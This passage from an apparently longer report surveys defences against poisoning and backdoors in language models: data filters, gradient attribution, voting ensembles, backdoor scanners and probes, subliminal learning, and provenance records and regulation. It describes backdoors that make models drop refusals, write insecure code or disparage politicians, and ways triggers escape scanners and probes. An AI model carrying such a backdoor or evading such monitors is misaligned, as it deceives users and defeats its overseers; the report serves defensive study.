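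If the same two poisoned examples are among 1,000 clean ones in the same pattern, they hardly affect the overall variation, which is now greatest in the second number. The poisoned examples score 0 and half of the clean ones score 4, so the developer would throw away only clean data.

If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. The added variance is 4 in the small dataset and about 0.05 in the large one. The method works when the added variance is large compared with the natural variation of the clean examples. At a poison rate of one example in a million, the poisoned average would have to lie 1,000 units from the clean average to add one unit of variance.

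Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues also proposed in 2018, splits the examples that share a label into two groups by their activations and treats a small, tight group as suspicious. In the ten-example dataset, it would put the two poisoned examples in their own group. In a larger dataset, the split might instead reflect a harmless difference, such as whether a question is about cooking or tax.

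Both methods come from work on image classifiers, where the activations for a dog labeled "cat" lie far from those for real cats. Text that a model learns to continue has no such labels. The activations should also come from a model that has already trained on the poison, so that the poison stands out. This is practical for fine-tuning, but filtering pretraining data this way requires a pretraining run first. The results on language models are discouraging, as the tests on preference comparisons showed.

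### Tracing a bad answer to its sources

Data attribution is the attempt to find which training examples caused a bad answer. The most direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model, and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Testing each of a million documents this way would take a million training runs.

A cheaper estimate uses gradients. The gradient *g* lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training on a document *z* with learning rate η changes the loss on the bad answer by roughly

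−η × *g*(answer) · *g*(*z*)

In a model with only two weights, suppose the gradient of the loss is (3, −1) for the bad answer, (2, 0) for document A and (−1, 1) for document B. With η = 0.01, training on A lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.06, while training on B raises it by 0.04. A lower loss makes the bad answer more probable, so A is more likely than B to have caused it.

Influence functions, a more exact version, also account for how the weights affect one another, which requires a table with a row and column for every weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need a table with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

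Even the simple estimate requires computing each document's gradient, which takes about as much work as training on the document once. Scoring a whole corpus therefore takes about as much computation as pretraining, which means weeks on a large cluster. Saving the gradients for later questions isn't practical, because each is as large as the model (14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each). A developer would more likely search for documents on the same subject as the bad answer and compute gradients for a few thousand of them. This could miss poison that doesn't resemble the answer.

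Attribution also can't begin until someone has seen the bad answer, which for a backdoor means someone has already set off the trigger. Removing documents one at a time can mislead. If an attacker planted 500 documents and 250 would have been enough, removing any single one changes almost nothing, so all 500 would wrongly appear harmless. Gradient-based attribution should be less prone to this mistake, since all the poisoned documents push the model in a similar direction. Attribution therefore seems more useful for cleaning up a known attack before retraining than for discovering one.

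### Voting with a guarantee

None of these methods is guaranteed to work against poison its designers didn't foresee. Partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, does have a guarantee of that kind. The developer splits the training data into groups that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. The developer assigns each example to a group by hashing it, so other examples don't affect its placement.

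Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a message is safe, unsafe or unclear. "Unsafe" gets 600 votes, "safe" gets 350 and "unclear" gets 50. A poisoned example that an attacker adds to the data lands in only one group, so it can corrupt only one model. The worst it can do is move one vote from "unsafe" to "safe", which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that the answer is certain to withstand is therefore

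(600 − 350) / 2 = 125

At worst, 125 poisoned examples in 125 different groups could tie the vote at 475 each. If ties go to "safe", the guarantee covers 124 poisoned examples. Deleting a clean example counts the same as adding a poisoned one. Altering an example can count as two changes, because the new version may join a different group, so the guarantee covers only about 62 alterations.

This guarantee holds for any kind of poisoned example, even if the attacker knows the method. But it applies to each answer separately. If the models split 480 to 470 on another message, that answer is safe against five poisoned examples at most. The figure of 125 is also a worst case, since an attacker might need far more than 125 examples to change 125 votes.

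The method doesn't suit pretraining, mainly because each model gets so little data. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 1,000 models would give each one 5.9 billion, which at 20 tokens per weight is enough for a model with about 300 million weights. The developer would have a thousand weak models instead of one good one and would need to run all of them for every answer. The models would also rarely write the same sentence, so a vote on whole sentences would rarely produce a clear winner. They could vote on one token at a time, but then an attacker could change a paragraph by poisoning just enough models to flip its closest vote.

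Using 1,000 models would also not protect against the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. With the same 25-point lead, the developer would need more than 2,000 models, each trained on half as much data. Fine-tuning 1,000 copies of one good pretrained model avoids the loss of quality, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be in every copy and could change every vote. The method seems better suited to small classifiers, such as those that filter training data.

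### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanning method for this situation. It needs the model's weights, but not the training data, knowledge of the trigger or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean examples. The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in these continuations.

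Next, it puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on the fragment while processing the question, which is surprisingly little for a trigger, because the model handles it almost separately. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how open the choice of the next token is. It is about 3 for 20 equally likely tokens and 0 for a certain one, and a trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to 0. The divergence term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

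The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Most of the tests used backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed sentence. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares it with two earlier scanners on most of the models.

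| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not be exact. The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In one of the five, the phrase the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

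The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. On a sharing site with thousands of clean models, a 20% rate would wrongly flag about 200 in every thousand, while a 0.1% rate would flag about one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the search. The last step used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone still has to decide which behaviours to test for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is unavoidable. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's output as reliably as a trigger does, and only someone who knows which changes are harmful can tell the two apart.

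### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet". It can't examine models available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces one fixed answer. The study also leaves out triggers that depend on context, as well as attackers who train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

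*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows why context is a problem. Its backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have set it off. A scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears among its candidates, though this test covered only the idea behind the first step and used simpler sampling than Microsoft's.

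Backdoors from pretraining might also be harder to find. Microsoft's team assumed that attackers plant backdoors through supervised fine-tuning and planted its own that way. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training makes a backdoor respond less to phrases that resemble the trigger, so a partly reconstructed trigger might no longer work. The further training may also have made the model forget the poisoned text.

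Backdoor scanners that do well in their designers' tests can do badly elsewhere. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports on more than 30,000 models and finds that existing detectors that need no clean data fail on most pretrained ones. The paper covers deep learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

### Searching for a known behaviour

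A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can search more directly. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The tester has the weights and knows, for example, that the model might stop refusing harmful requests, but not what would trigger this.

Their simplest method, token look-up, adds each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to some 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. Testing one model this way means generating about 3.6 million answers. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The team had included the trigger among the candidates, which is reasonable for a single token because a tester could try the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, so the method can't easily find longer triggers.

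Three methods that use gradients to search for a planted trigger found only jailbreaks, which are phrases that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. Jailbreaks also make token look-up unreliable. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative.

Hughes and colleagues had some success in separating triggers from jailbreaks. They measured σ₁, which is large when small changes to the input strongly alter how the weights control a behaviour such as refusal, and computed

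ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers.

Some backdoors had no trigger word and made the model write negatively about a public figure when that person came up. The strongest examples at each model size worked 55% to 100% of the time. Token search can't find these backdoors unless the tester already suspects who the target is. A tester might still discover one by trying the wrong name, because a backdoor for one politician also responded to the names of other prominent politicians, in up to 97% of prompts.

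Poisoning also shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but barely changed average scores across four benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores. But they measured the shift against a matching clean model, which their tester doesn't have, so it would be hard for the tester to know what score to expect.

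### Watching for the trigger in use

A developer could instead try to detect the trigger when it appears in an input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although their training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An AUROC of 99% means that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99 times out of 100.

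Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a tester doesn't have. This is a good objection to using probes before release. It matters less once the model is deployed, because the attacker supplies the trigger and the probe only has to detect its effect in time to block the answer.

False alarms are a more serious problem, as they are in audits of fine-tuning jobs. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. The models are also now old, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that another model family, or a backdoor trained against a known probe, may not produce the same signal.

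### Subliminal learning

Content filters rely on harmful training data containing something harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers then train a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says a cat, and does so more often than it did before training.

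Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The lists contain no reference to cats for a human reader to find.

The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turns the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the table that shows how each weight affects the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. Training the student to copy those outputs changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, and the product of this change with *d* is

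*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, if at all, and may also transfer the preference for cats. If the student starts from a different base model, its *J* is different and the argument fails. This fits Draganov and colleagues' report that the effect was close to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on GPT-4o's numbers.

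Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They used small models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, and counted a run as successful if the student preferred the animal more than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, in successful runs only.

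| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The students in the lower rows did acquire the preference, but usually so weakly that it would hardly matter in practice.

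Whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference also depends on how the developer trains it. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. At rank 32, the student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. That seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia while training all the weights. It may be fragile in some models and fairly robust in others.

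A developer may be able to detect a biased teacher by comparing how often each number occurs in its lists with how often it occurs in lists from an unbiased model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal lies in these frequencies. A similar test by Cloud and colleagues on chat models largely eliminated the effect, so the frequencies may reveal little in those models.

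Subliminal learning can happen by accident when a developer trains on another model's output, as many now do, but an attacker could also use it deliberately. Draganov and colleagues report that a related attack worked across model families and that none of the 11 data filters and rewriting methods they tested reliably removed it. They recommend also auditing the trained model, which sometimes revealed the attack, and recording where the data came from. A developer can't tell from a list of numbers which model generated it, so they need a record from whoever produced the data.

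## Provenance records and the rules that require them

A provenance record shows where data came from, who changed it and when. A developer can use it to check that the data going into a training run is the data that someone originally collected, and to find out who supplied an example that later turns out to be poisoned. The record doesn't detect poison by itself, unlike filters and scanners, which look for poison in the data or in the trained model.

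### One dataset from crawl to training run

Suppose a university group builds a dataset for an assistant that answers questions about bicycle repair. On 4 March, its crawler downloads 40,000 forum pages. The group removes junk and duplicates, leaving 12,000 pages, and has a language model turn them into questions and answers. Two students correct the answers by hand. The group uploads the file to a sharing site, and a month later a company downloads it and fine-tunes a model on it.

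A useful record would give each page's address, its licence, the time the crawler fetched it and a hash. For every later step, it would give the program and settings (or the names of the students who did it), a list of everyone who could write to the files, and hashes of the data before and after. Whoever is responsible for a step would sign its entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. A hash alone is weaker, because an intruder who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash next to it, but can't sign the new hash without the private key.

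The group can also link the entries by computing, for step *i*,

*h*ᵢ = hash(entry *i*, hash of the data after step *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters the first entry, *h*₁ and every hash after it change. The group could still recompute the whole chain and sign it again, so someone outside the group should keep a copy of the latest hash.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends a signed ledger of this kind, in which people can add entries but not change old ones. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the database for changes.

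The table shows what each entry in the bicycle record could reveal.

| Entry | Could expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Pages from a known propaganda network | A false comment on a respected forum |
| Collection date | A page fetched after its domain changed hands | A page that was false from the start |
| Licence | A repackaged copy with a different licence from the original | Nearly all poisoning |
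| Transformations | Examples in the output that match nothing in the input | Poison in the pages as collected |
| Write access | Edits by someone who shouldn't have been able to make them | Malicious edits by an authorised person |
| Signed hash | A file that someone swapped after the signing | Anything that was in the file before |

Some of these checks need more than the record. The collection date reveals a purchased domain only if someone compares it with the domain's registration history. To check the cleaning step, the company would need to run the same program on the original pages and compare the hash of the result with the recorded one. That works for removing duplicates, but not for the students' corrections, and rarely for the rewriting, because a language model usually gives a slightly different answer each time. The record can at least include the name of the model that did the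 rewriting, which a developer worried about subliminal learning would want to know.

### An accurate record of poisoned data

Suppose that on 3 March someone posts dangerous advice about brake cables on one of the forums. The crawler fetches the page the next day. The record gives the right address, time and hash, every signature is valid, and the company trains its model on the page. The record proves that nobody has changed the page since the group collected it, but not that the advice was sound when it was collected.

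Most attacks on public data, such as malicious Wikipedia edits, happen before a provenance record is created. An annotator can sign a false preference label as easily as a true one, and an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can give it a flawless record. NSA guidance notes that content credentials, which are signed details attached to a picture or other media file, don't on their own show whether the content is "true".

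Signatures still make repeat attacks harder. A developer who finds one poisoned dataset can discard everything else signed with the same key. But anyone can create a new key for free, so this works only if someone verifies who owns each key. The guidance encourages organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which verify this.

It also advises developers to consider requiring a formal certificate from suppliers that datasets and models are free of known compromised data. This seems reasonable, but the certificate covers only poison that others have already found and reported. A supplier can honestly sign it for a dataset that contains a new backdoor.

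### After someone finds the poison

Records are probably most useful after someone discovers an attack. Say a cyclist complains about the assistant's advice on brake cables, and the company searches the training data and finds the forum page the advice came from. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of tracing poison forensics. The record shows how the page got into the data and which other pages came from the same site. If it includes the poster's username, the company can also find everything else that person wrote.

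The group can also use the record to see how much work it has to redo. Poison that arrived with the crawl went through every later step, so the group must remove the pages and repeat the rewriting for whatever came from them. If one of the students had added the advice, the group could go back to the version before the corrections and keep the rest.

To find the affected models, the company then lists every model whose training run used a file with the poisoned file's hash, every model fine-tuned from one of those, and every dataset that any of these models generated. A model on the list may not have learned the bad advice. But the company now knows what to ask, so it can test each model in minutes, which is far easier than scanning for an unknown backdoor. For the models that fail, it can return to the last copy saved before the poisoned data was used and repeat the training from there.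 Without records, it would have to guess which copy that is.

### How complete the records are

The best-known attempt to fill in missing records is by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author chose, often a more permissive one. The annotators reduced the unspecified share from over 72% to 30% by reading papers, repositories and licence pages.

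The audit was less successful at establishing when text was collected. It uses the date when the dataset's creators published their work, which is only the latest date the text could have been gathered. A developer trying to find out whether a page was collected before or after its domain changed owners would need a much more exact date.

This audit is three years old, but newer counts aren't encouraging. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, as the table shows.

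| What the model's page declares | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its training datasets | 136,890 | 7.1% |
| The base model it came from | 568,496 | 29.6% |

Even if no model declared both, at least 63% declared neither. So if someone discovered poison in a popular dataset, a search of these pages would miss most of the models trained on it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) also reports that only 7.7% of the models had at least one "like", so many are probably experiments that nobody uses, and the models people rely on may be better documented. Of the 3,338 datasets it audited more closely, 34.7% had no README, the file in which a publisher would normally explain where the data came from.

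Even when a model page declares its training data, the declaration isn't always usable. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that the dataset names on model pages are often incomplete, for example because the organisation's name is missing, and resolved them by searching the site for the full name. The declaration also usually omits the dataset's version, so even a correct name may not show whether the model was trained on the data before or after someone poisoned it. Uploaders fill in these details themselves. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, relies on such self-reported labels and excludes models that don't declare their training data.

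All of these audits mainly assess legal risk, so they deal mostly with licences and declared links between datasets and models. They give only indirect evidence about whether publishers keep signed hashes or lists of who had write access. But if publishers often omit something as simple as a licence, it seems unlikely that many keep a signed log of every edit.

Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is meant to let programs read dataset descriptions. It has fields for the licence, the creator and the hashes of files. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many datasets by copying details from each dataset's page, so the files lack whatever the publisher left out. The number of files containing a hash that someone could check would therefore be a more useful measure of adoption than the total number of files, but it is unclear how many contain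 one.

### Guidance and law

Several official texts recommend or require some form of provenance, but only the European Union's AI Act is binding.

| Text | What it asks for | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, March 2025 | Published hashes, provenance and integrity records | Nobody |
| Guidance from NSA, CISA and partners, May 2025 | Signed ledger, hash checks, certificates from suppliers | Nobody |
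| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Management of data, including its origin and preparation | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Measures against data and model poisoning "where appropriate" | The same providers, from the same dates |

Vassilev and colleagues state that their document is voluntary and has no legal force. They suggest that developers clean a dataset first and then protect it with provenance and integrity records. This order makes sense because signing an uncleaned dataset would only preserve the poison, but it relies on the cleaning having worked, and they acknowledge that poison in a large corpus may be very difficult to find.

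The guidance from NSA and its partners is aimed at defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that these organisations are "encouraged" to review it. A buyer could still bind a supplier to parts of the guidance by writing them into a contract.

Some of the advice is now outdated. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that this does little against a backdoor unless the model trains on the clean data after the poisoned data. The guidance also treats sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow ones as ordinary drift, but a backdoor would normally cause neither until someone used the trigger.

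The AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A second group is AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data management that covers how and where the provider got the data and how the provider labelled, cleaned and updated it. The article doesn't mention poisoning, hashes or signatures. A provider could presumably comply with a written description of its sources, which wouldn't show whether anyone had since changed the files.

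Article 15(5) mentions poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system's protections must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The requirement for pre-trained components could be hard to meet. A company that builds hiring software by fine-tuning someone else's model is responsible for the software, but may not know what data the model was pretrained on. Unless the model's developer provides a record of that data, the company can do little except test the model and ask for assurances.

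These duties were due to start applying to the first group of systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for that group and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its reasons include late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected. Systems put on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. So the provider of a hiring tool sold to a private company in November 2027 might never have to document the training data under Article 10, even if the company keeps using the tool.

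An ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, but developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, including publishing a summary of the content they trained on. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's note, points out that the postponement doesn't affect the duties that already apply to these models. The summary describes only roughly what kinds of data went into a model, so it wouldn't help someone find out whether the model had trained on a particular poisoned page.

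### What strict sourcing would cost

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the 3.15 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's final selection would take only about 100 gigabytes. Finding out who wrote the documents, and whether to trust them, takes far more work than storing the hashes.

For most web pages, nobody can do this. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Taken literally, this advice would cut off many university groups and small companies from the main source of pretraining text.

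The guidance also suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed. For text, this rule would probably discard much harmless material, since a page about a village's history may exist in only one place. It would also favour the Pravda network, whose many sites carry the same stories. A developer would have to count independent sources instead of websites, which again means finding out who runs each site.

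Strict rules on licences would also shrink the supply of data. Mahari and colleagues found that datasets closed to commercial use dominated in creative tasks, less common languages and newer text. A company that used only data clearly licensed for commercial use would have a narrower choice, and most of the data it gave up would be free of poison. Such rules may be worthwhile for legal reasons, but they are an inefficient way to avoid poison, because an attacker can attach any licence to a dataset.

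Keeping provenance records would take up a larger share of a small developer's resources. Large companies can employ people to trace sources, while a group of three researchers would have to take time away from research to do it. Tools can help somewhat. Mahari and colleagues released one that automatically summarises a collection's sources and licences, so developers who combine hundreds of datasets don't have to do it by hand. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the EU's 2026 changes also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies. This makes the law easier to comply with, but could leave less information for investigating an attack.

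Large developers have a different objection. They don't want to reveal their training data. Mahari and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason developers disclose less than they used to. Another argument for secrecy is security, since a public list of sources would show an attacker which domains to buy and which forums to post on. LAION's lists of web addresses made split-view poisoning possible in this way.

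A developer could keep the full record private and publish only the latest hash in its chain. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the data, but it would let an auditor detect whether the developer had later rewritten the record. After an incident, the auditor could check whether the poisoned files were in the record and which models had been trained on them. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have to trust that the developer had recorded all its training data.
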